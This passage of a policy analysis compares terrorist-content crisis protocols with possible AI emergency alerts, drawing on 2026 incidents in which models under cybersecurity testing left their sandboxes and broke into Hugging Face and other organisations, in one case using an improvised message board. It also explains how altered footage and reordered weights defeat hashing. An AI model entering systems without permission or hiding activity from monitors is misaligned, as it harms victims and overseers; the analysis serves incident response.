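O'Leary's letter followed two days later. She wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for contacting police more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June. The company also promised:

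- direct points of contact with Canadian police
- better detection of banned users who open new accounts
- periodic checks of the thresholds that its automated systems use to flag possible violence
- work with the Canadian government on the referral criteria, and more openness about the reports it makes to police.

OpenAI had begun refining its criteria "several months" earlier, possibly before the attack. If the new criteria were in place by then, the company can't have applied them to all the accounts it had already banned, or it would have reported this one. In March, Solomon told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to carry out such a review by re-examining every message the company had flagged in the past year and deciding again whether the RCMP should see it (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

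#### How Canada's politicians responded

Altman apologised to the town in April. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". In February, Eby had called for a national threshold for reporting by AI companies, which would give them less discretion over when to report.

The federal government introduced Bill C-34, a wider online safety law, on 10 June. It would require companies that run chatbots to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have crisis intervention protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province had wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

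After the Mother Jones report, Sharma asked the federal government to also change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held to account. Robert Diab, a law professor, told The Canadian Press that existing offences and the bill would together give police and prosecutors what they need. Prime Minister Mark Carney said only that parliament would address the issue that session. On 23 October the bill was still at second reading, according to EconoTimes' *Canada’s Proposed Digital Safety Regulator Has No Announced Launch Date* (2026).

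### Why a warning before an attack is different

The crisis protocols did not cover what OpenAI knew in June 2025. GIFCT's process starts only after violence has happened, and hashes are useless when there is no file to match. GIFCT also keeps information about users out of its database, but a warning about a possible attacker is of little use unless it helps police identify the person. The most important recipient of such a warning is the police force where that person lives, rather than 40 other technology companies.

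The decision is also much harder before an attack. When GIFCT's board considers an activation, the violence is already public and the main uncertainty is how far the footage will spread. OpenAI's reviewers had to predict from a set of conversations whether someone would kill.

False alarms are unavoidable in this kind of prediction because attackers are so rare. O'Leary wrote that hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products. In a hypothetical example, a service has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning an attack. If its screening catches all 50 but wrongly flags one innocent user in 100,000, it also flags about 5,000 innocent people, and only about one flagged user in a hundred is planning an attack. Human review would remove many of the false alarms, but the reviewers usually have only the conversation to judge from.

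A lower threshold has drawbacks. OpenAI has said it tries not to report people too readily, partly because a police visit to someone's home can be distressing. Police also have limited time for each report, and some troubled users might stop talking openly to a chatbot that could direct them to help. Even so, OpenAI concluded that its threshold had been too high in this case.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. It would have given police eight months to act, but OpenAI's reviewers had seen no imminent plan in the account.

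A warning between companies might also have helped someone notice the second account or the activity on Roblox. But a shared list of suspicious people would be far more intrusive than a shared list of videos. If one company banned a user by mistake, that person might lose access to several services at once, without learning which company banned them first. This is a more serious form of Douek's objection to content cartels.

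### What generated video does to the rules

AI also causes problems for the part of the system that GIFCT did design, the search for known footage. If someone asks a model for a video of a shooting, hashes of the real footage won't catch the result, and a second request will produce a different video. Members could hash each fake and block copies of it, but that wouldn't catch the next one. In the Kuching activation, members added about 27 distinct items an hour, and one person with a video generator could plausibly produce new fakes faster than that.

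People can also use AI to alter real footage. Even slight cropping can get a still image past PDQ, one of GIFCT's hashing methods. A tool that redraws every frame from a slightly different angle would very probably get past it too, while viewers could still recognise the killing. Before such tools existed, making hundreds of substantially different versions took many people or a lot of patience.

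Generated video also makes it harder to apply the rule that limits a Perpetrator Content Incident (PCI) to material from the attacker or an accomplice. The viewpoint of helmet-camera footage is good evidence of who filmed it, because hardly anyone else could have been standing there. If a convincing video can be generated from the same viewpoint, the viewpoint is no longer good evidence.

Moderators might then mistake a fake for the attacker's video in the first hour and share its hash under the name of the attack. Police who saw the fake might look for a second gunman who doesn't exist, much as officers in Christchurch mistook delayed footage for a new attack. Moderators might also dismiss the real video as a fake, which would delay the alert while copies spread.

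AI developers could help with this in a way that social media companies can't, because a developer may be able to tell from a hidden watermark or its own records whether its model made a particular clip. A quick answer would be useful even if it ruled out only one model. But users can sometimes remove watermarks, and a developer has no records of what people generate with downloaded models on their own computers. The more developers GIFCT can reach, the more models it can rule out, so the absence of OpenAI and many smaller companies matters here too.

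GIFCT ran a working group on AI in 2025, and its research arm briefed members on the subject at the annual meeting in November 2026, according to GIFCT. But its public list of activations doesn't show whether any of them involved AI-generated footage.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The largest AI developers have a separate organisation for threats to AI systems themselves, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit launched in July 2023. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its executive director said at a hearing in June (Meserole, 2026). All except OpenAI also appear on GIFCT's list.

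In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed an agreement on sharing information with each other. Sharing is voluntary, as Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* makes clear. The agreement covers three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes with examples:

- Weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (ways to get a model past its safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in the data a model learns from).
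- Threats from people who try to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who they are and how they operate.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Sharing a jailbreak is a little like sharing a hash, because one company's discovery lets the others check their own systems. But a hash is fairly safe to share, whereas if a jailbreak leaked, the people the companies want to stop could use it. That is a good reason to begin with six companies that have signed a confidentiality arrangement, even though smaller developers may have the same weaknesses.

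The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 says that members have used the agreement to share all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use prompts", meaning questions about biology or computer security that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. It did not publish how often or how quickly members shared information, or what anyone fixed as a result.

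OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Forum in April 2026 to share signs that Chinese companies were copying their models by training on the models' answers, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post that relays a Bloomberg report. If so, the three developers had an obvious commercial reason to cooperate, since they were protecting their own products. This isn't good evidence of how they would behave if one of them had to admit to its rivals that it had lost control of a model.

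The agreement covers exchanges between companies, so it gives governments no access. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI developers first, and to build channels that include governments "as needed".

The Frontier Model Forum's later brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes the agreement from two other activities. In incident reporting, a company informs an authority after the event, within a set period. In incident response, the people affected work together in real time to contain the damage. GIFCT's protocol is a form of incident response, although the organization's hash database also supports everyday sharing.

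### The Paris Call and the reporting laws

In November 2026, Macron, who had launched the Christchurch Call with Ardern, hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The declaration includes promises of incident reporting and rapid alerts. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies that signed on 9 November, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. A slightly later list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. The declaration was still open to new supporters, which would explain the additions but not the omission.

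According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Anthropic and Microsoft are the only companies that belong to both GIFCT and the Frontier Model Forum and have signed the Call.

The text calls rapid alert systems "essential" and says they should build on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. The signatories see value in companies and governments sharing timely information, among themselves and with each other, about serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm. They also want to agree on how to classify incidents, so that everyone who receives a warning understands it the same way.

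The practical commitment is weaker. On any new mechanism, the signatories agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". They have not named an organisation to run the alerts or set a threshold or deadline. Stanciuc reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

The Christchurch Call of May 2019 was almost as vague about a crisis protocol as the Paris Call, yet two protocols followed within about four months. On the day of the Christchurch Call, the companies firmly committed to creating one, and GIFCT already existed to run it. The Paris Call has no comparable commitment, and two of the largest AI developers haven't signed it.

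It also isn't clear whether the Paris alerts would cover a case like Tumbler Ridge. A user's violent conversations could count as an early sign of serious harm, but the incidents named in the text involve cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems.

Some developers already have legal duties to report incidents. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A California law passed in 2025 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and to inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

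| Channel | Hub | Trigger | Speed | Government access | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFCT's Incident Response Framework | GIFCT's staff and Operating Board | An attack with an online side | About 2 h 20 min to 20 h 35 min from attack to activation in five cases | Affected governments receive some alerts but have no vote | Place, date and type of each activation |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | The Forum | A member chooses to share; no incident necessary | No times published | None under the agreement | General updates without counts |
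| Paris Call alerts | None named | Serious cyber and AI control incidents, and early signs of serious harm; no threshold yet | "Timely", with no deadline | Governments would send and receive information | No arrangement yet |
| EU and California reporting duties | The EU's AI Office; California authorities | A serious or critical safety incident | Without undue delay in the EU; 15 days or 24 hours in California | Governments receive the reports | Reports go to officials, not directly to the public |

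Of these four, only GIFCT has a public record of warning many companies during an event. If an AI developer discovered today that someone was using its model to attack hospitals in several countries, it could tell its rivals through the Forum and report to the regulators. To reach the other governments, it would have to rely on existing cybersecurity channels or its staff's own contacts.

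## Which parts of the model would work in an AI emergency?

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site where people publish AI models. No shared crisis protocol covered such an event, and a week passed before the two companies established whose models had done it.

An AI version could copy six parts of the terrorist-content protocols: an agreed trigger, a neutral hub, a contact directory, a signal that companies can share without sharing the underlying material, separate decisions by each company, and a stand-down followed by a debrief. No published proposal seems to assess, part by part, whether these would work in an AI emergency, so the assessment here is original.

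### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's models were taking a cybersecurity test, which measures how well a model can break into computers. Developers switch off some safeguards for such tests, so they rely on keeping the model off the internet. The main dates come from OpenAI (2026), its later technical report, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

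- 11 to 13 July: OpenAI's models compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the break-in.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity during a test.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds Hugging Face login credentials among files that its models had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face says it has already replaced two of them because of the break-in.
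- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.
- 23 July: Anthropic starts reviewing its own tests, and stops all its cybersecurity tests the same day.
- 24 July: Anthropic finds three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models entered real organisations' systems.
- 27 July: Anthropic starts notifying the three organisations.
- 30 July: Anthropic tells the public.

Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that had happened in January, and Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. In Anthropic's and Meta's cases, configuration errors had left the models connected to the internet.

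Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew an AI agent had attacked it but not which model the agent used. OpenAI held the evidence that would have identified the model. This is the biggest difference from a massacre video, which any moderator can recognise. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models had entered hadn't noticed, and might never have found out without Anthropic's review.

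The company that holds the evidence of an AI emergency may also have caused it. Twitch reports somebody else's crime when it reports an attacker's video, but OpenAI had to report its own models. A month later, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A developer's lawyers will consider this legal risk before they approve a call to a rival.

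### Two other kinds of emergency

#### Stolen weights

Suppose someone steals the weights of a leading AI model (the numbers it learned in training) and posts them for download. Anyone with enough computing power could then run the model without its developer's safeguards.

This resembles the spread of a video, but the files are much larger. If they total one terabyte, downloading them takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, and 2 hours and 13 minutes on a connection ten times as fast. GIFCT's quickest known activation, at Buffalo, came 2 hours and 20 minutes after the attack began. A response that fast would stop many home users but not the best-equipped ones, who may be the most dangerous.

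Removing copies also achieves less for weights than for videos. A video does more harm as more people watch it, so removing most copies prevents much of the harm. But a capable attacker may need only one copy of the weights, and can keep it after every website has deleted the files.

#### One attacker, several models

In the other case, an attacker uses several companies' models during a live cyberattack. He might ask one model to find a weakness and another to write code to exploit it. Each developer sees only a few requests, which may look harmless, while the victim sees the attack but not the models used in it.

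Part of this has already happened. In May 2026, Google reported that hackers had used an AI model to find a previously unknown weakness in a popular administration tool. Fortune (2026) reports that Google notified the affected company and the police, and disrupted the operation before it did any damage. Google did not name the model, but said it was most likely neither its own Gemini nor Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If Google didn't know which model it was, it needed a way to ask every other developer to check whether it was theirs.

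### The six parts compared

| Part | Stolen weights | One attacker, several models | A model in real systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Clear once the developer confirms that the files are its own | Unclear, because each company sees only part of the attack | Clear, if staff notice and report it |
| Hub | Reaches hosting sites quickly | Puts the companies' separate clues together | Asks developers whose model it was |
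| Directory | Hosting sites and cloud companies | Developers, victims and police | Victims, whom nobody can list in advance |
| Signal | File hashes, until someone alters the copy | Malware hashes, server addresses, account details | Server addresses, stolen credentials |
| Separate decisions | One site that refuses can undo the others' work | Work well if companies check with police before closing accounts | Work well while the developer can still stop the model |
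| Stand-down | No natural end | The attacker has lost access | The developer has stopped the model and the victims have secured their systems |

#### Trigger

GIFCT's trigger depends on facts that people can check quickly, such as whether the attacker made the video. An AI trigger would need facts that are just as easy to check, but they would come from a company's internal logs, which staff may misinterpret.

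On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to models using an improvised message board and decided the test could continue. A month earlier, Axios reports, another team had seen a model using the message board and models going online without permission. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response.

In its technical report, OpenAI promises new rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who can halt a test. The outline covers notices to affected parties but doesn't mention warnings to other developers.

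The reporting laws set a much higher bar. California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident in the same way, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the four categories require actual harm. The other requires that a model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face breach arguably doesn't qualify. They object that a company may have to investigate to find out whether these conditions apply, although reports are meant to supply that kind of information.

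By contrast, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in a developer's "national security case", a document that the developer would have to write before releasing a model. This definition would catch near misses, but it is too broad for an alert that wakes people at night.

A trigger for emergencies could fall between the two, requiring a concrete event, such as unauthorised access to a real system, but not proof of intent, cause or serious damage.

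#### Hub

GIFCT can act as a hub because its members mostly agree about attackers' videos and none of them committed the attack. In an AI emergency, a board like GIFCT's might have to vote on whether one of its own members had made a dangerous mistake. The other members would be that company's rivals, who could gain from its embarrassment or could worry that they will be next.

An AI hub should therefore forward warnings without voting on them. The obvious candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, the non-profit through which six large developers already share information about threats. According to its brief on incidents, it has built legal and technical arrangements to protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. A new organisation would have to repeat that work.

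Competition law limits what rival companies may agree on. A warning about a weakness is unlikely to cause legal problems, but a joint promise to delay new models or refuse the same customer might. The hub can reduce this risk by passing on facts and letting each company decide how to respond.

The Forum has gaps as a hub, though. Hugging Face isn't a member, and the agreement gives governments no access. The Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that details of how members implement and use the agreement were unclear. The Forum has since reported that shared information led to concrete improvements, but outsiders still can't tell whether the Forum can reach all six companies outside working hours.

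#### Contact directory

GIFCT and the Christchurch Call can list their contacts in advance because attackers' footage tends to reach the same platforms. Nobody can list the victims of an AI emergency in advance, because a model or an attacker with internet access could break into almost any organisation's systems.

Anthropic found its three incidents on a Friday and notified the organisations on the Monday. By Thursday it still had not reached one of them. The delay probably did little extra harm, since the incidents were weeks or months old, but during a live attack it could be disastrous. National cybersecurity teams already pass warnings to companies in their countries, so a developer that can't find the right person at a company could call the national team.

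The directory should also include firms that run tests for developers. A news report quoted by Willison (2026) says that a company called Irregular ran the test in which Google's model entered real systems, and that the company was also involved in incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. With one call, Irregular could have told several developers to check their tests for the same fault.

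Governments may already have part of a directory. OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Christchurch Call in November 2023, according to Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023). If the Call's crisis contacts include them, officials in dozens of countries can already reach two leading developers. It is unclear whether those contacts would handle a runaway model or only terrorist content.

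#### A signal that companies can share

A hash lets GIFCT's members look for a video without sending it to each other. Whether this would work in an AI emergency depends on what they are looking for.

An ordinary file hash can identify exact copies of stolen weights, but the hash changes if someone stores the numbers less precisely, trains the model a little further or splits the files differently. Hosting sites could instead compare the numbers themselves, much as PDQ compares the light and dark areas of a picture, so that slight rounding would make little difference.

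A determined uploader could defeat a simple version of this too. The units inside a layer of a neural network have no fixed order, so the uploader can swap them, together with their connections, and the model will still give the same answers. The site would then have to undo the reordering or test the model on prepared questions, and either would take longer than looking up a hash.

During a cyberattack, companies can share malware hashes and the addresses of the attacker's servers, as security teams already do. Account details are more useful for finding the attacker on another service, but they are personal information, which GIFCT keeps out of its database.

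Hashing doesn't always hide such details. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that tests a billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds. Companies would therefore have to treat a hashed phone number almost as carefully as the number itself.

Login credentials are often long and random, which makes them much harder to guess from a hash. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by discovering that they had the same stolen credentials, and Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server. They could have matched the credentials by exchanging hashes, without either company revealing a working credential to the other.

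A developer can share clues like these without giving away how its model works. Full records of what a model did are more sensitive because they may expose trade secrets or a victim's weaknesses. Anthropic published one such record with light redactions and withheld the others to protect the affected organisations.

#### Separate decisions

Each GIFCT member applies its own rules to a video, which limits the damage if the original warning was wrong. This practice would transfer well to AI emergencies. After a warning, one developer might close an account, another might pause a test, and a third might find that the problem doesn't affect it.

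The main weakness is the same as at Buffalo, where the most popular copy of the video was on a site with nobody working at the time. If one site keeps stolen weights online, removing them from other sites achieves much less. Companies that act separately could also spoil an investigation, because closing one account may prompt the attacker to destroy evidence elsewhere. Europol's referral system already helps police avoid this problem, so an AI warning could include a request to wait before closing accounts.

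Separate decisions would not be enough if a developer couldn't stop its own model or refused to. The companies that signed the Paris Call promised shutdown mechanisms, Stanciuc reports, but an alert network has no power to make anyone use them.

#### Stand-down and debrief

GIFCT ends an activation when attempts to upload the video decline. AI emergencies have no comparable single measure, and responders may first declare one over too early. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down everything involving the family of research models behind the breach. On 29 July they found another version and shut that down too.

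The first explanation can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how well the models follow their developer's intentions). In September, after closer study, it concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and tended to explain away signs that their targets were real. It regretted making "such strong claims" about what the models had believed. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal, recommends preserving the evidence before a preferred explanation becomes the official account.

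AI companies have already gone further than GIFCT with their debriefs. OpenAI published a detailed timeline with the times of the main events, which GIFCT's notices rarely include. Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and allowed staff to share confidential information with it. But these steps were voluntary, so a less open company could publish nothing.

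### Who has proposed an AI version?

Jacinda Ardern has argued that the Christchurch Call is a model for governing AI. In a Washington Post opinion piece quoted in NZEdge's *Jacinda Ardern Says There's a Model to Govern AI*, she calls collaboration "the only option" because the technology is changing so fast. She is mainly concerned with who should make the rules. The Call brought governments, companies and civil society together without waiting for a treaty, and AI developers could join a similar effort.

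Ardern's main example of a crisis response, the Buffalo livestream, is better evidence for fast action by one company than for a shared protocol. In an extract published by The Living Library, she writes that the Call's new protocols enabled companies to stop the livestream within two minutes. But Twitch stopped it on its own, more than two hours before GIFCT activated its protocol.

Lensen also wants New Zealand to build on the reputation it gained from the Call, but by leading work on AI standards, not on alerts. Other proposals for AI crises mostly start from different models:

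- Chatham House (2026) wants governments to give AI security institutes formal powers in a crisis, with triggers that they define beforehand. In another text, Chatham House suggests that a United Nations technology office could write protocols for cross-border incidents.
- *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points to humanitarian aid, where a lead agency is responsible for each area, such as shelter or health.
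- The Shared AI Findings Exchange, proposed by a working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance, would collect reports of AI-related security incidents and share them with affected organisations. Channel Dive reports that members would have four business days to notify the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report.

Four business days would suit a system for learning from incidents but is too long for an alert. OpenAI's models took about three days to compromise parts of Hugging Face.

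#### The case against a voluntary protocol

Few people seem to have criticised the comparison with terrorist content directly, but several have criticised voluntary reporting by AI companies. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet, so a voluntary protocol may penalise the members it most needs. In a letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and disclosure duties, and argued that the country could not wait for a more serious case.

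The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Anthropic told organisations about break-ins they hadn't detected, which is hard to explain if companies disclose only what they can't hide. But it began its review only after OpenAI's announcement, which came after Hugging Face had already reported the break-in. Nobody knows whether other companies found similar incidents and said nothing.

Mandatory reporting would deal with that silence better than a voluntary protocol. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that a duty to report doesn't give anyone the ability to respond. It also expects companies to share less if an informal warning automatically triggers a legal report. The two systems should therefore be separate, so that companies quickly call those who can limit the damage and send the authorities a fuller report later.

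Governments and victims would also need to be able to start an alert, because developers won't detect every threat. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* notes that some state-run influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems, and that intelligence agencies and journalists discovered them.

### The smallest protocol worth having

The evidence supports a protocol for making urgent calls, not a new regulator or a shared database of suspicious users. It could work without a vote, and any one of these events would trigger it:

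- A developer confirms that its model's weights are outside its control.
- A developer finds that its model, or someone using it, has entered a real system without permission.
- A victim or government has good evidence that an AI model is taking part in an attack, even if it doesn't know whose model it is.

This would produce a manageable number of alerts. Developers and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed about ten cases of models taking unauthorised actions on real systems between July and September 2026, counting each company whose systems Google's model entered as a separate case. Attacks by people using AI would add more alerts, so the hub might have to limit those to attacks in progress that another company could help stop.

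#### Who calls whom

The developer first calls the organisation under attack. If it can't reach anyone within a few hours, it calls the national cybersecurity team. Within 24 hours, it also sends a notice to the Frontier Model Forum, or whichever organisation acts as the hub.

The hub forwards the notice to a person on duty at each developer and at any testing firm or hosting site that could help. It also informs one contact in each affected government. If weights are stolen, the hub could ask GIFCT to pass the file hashes to its members, which include several file hosts. A victim that doesn't know which developer to call can contact the hub directly.

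Each recipient checks its own systems and replies within two days that it has found something, found nothing or needs more time. Anthropic found three incidents within a day or so of starting its review, so two days is realistic for a first search. It later found a fourth in records the search had missed, so a reply of "found nothing" should not count as proof that there was no incident.

#### What the notice contains

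A notice needs only five things:

- what happened, and when
- whether it is still going on
- clues that recipients can search for, such as server addresses or hashes of files and credentials
- what the sender wants recipients to do, including whether to wait before closing accounts
- what the sender doesn't know yet.

The notice should leave out explanations of the model's behaviour, full records, release plans and customers' names, except where police need a name. Governments could agree not to treat the notice as an admission of fault, while remaining free to investigate the event.

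When the immediate danger has passed, the hub ends the alert, and a short public account follows within 30 days. The account should include the times of the event, its discovery and the first warning, so that outsiders can measure the delay.

Under this protocol, Hugging Face could have sent a notice on 16 July, the day it announced the break-in. OpenAI learned of the announcement and contacted Hugging Face the next day, but asked only whether its own data was safe. In a notice, Hugging Face would have asked OpenAI to check whether its models were responsible, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring tool raised the alarm.
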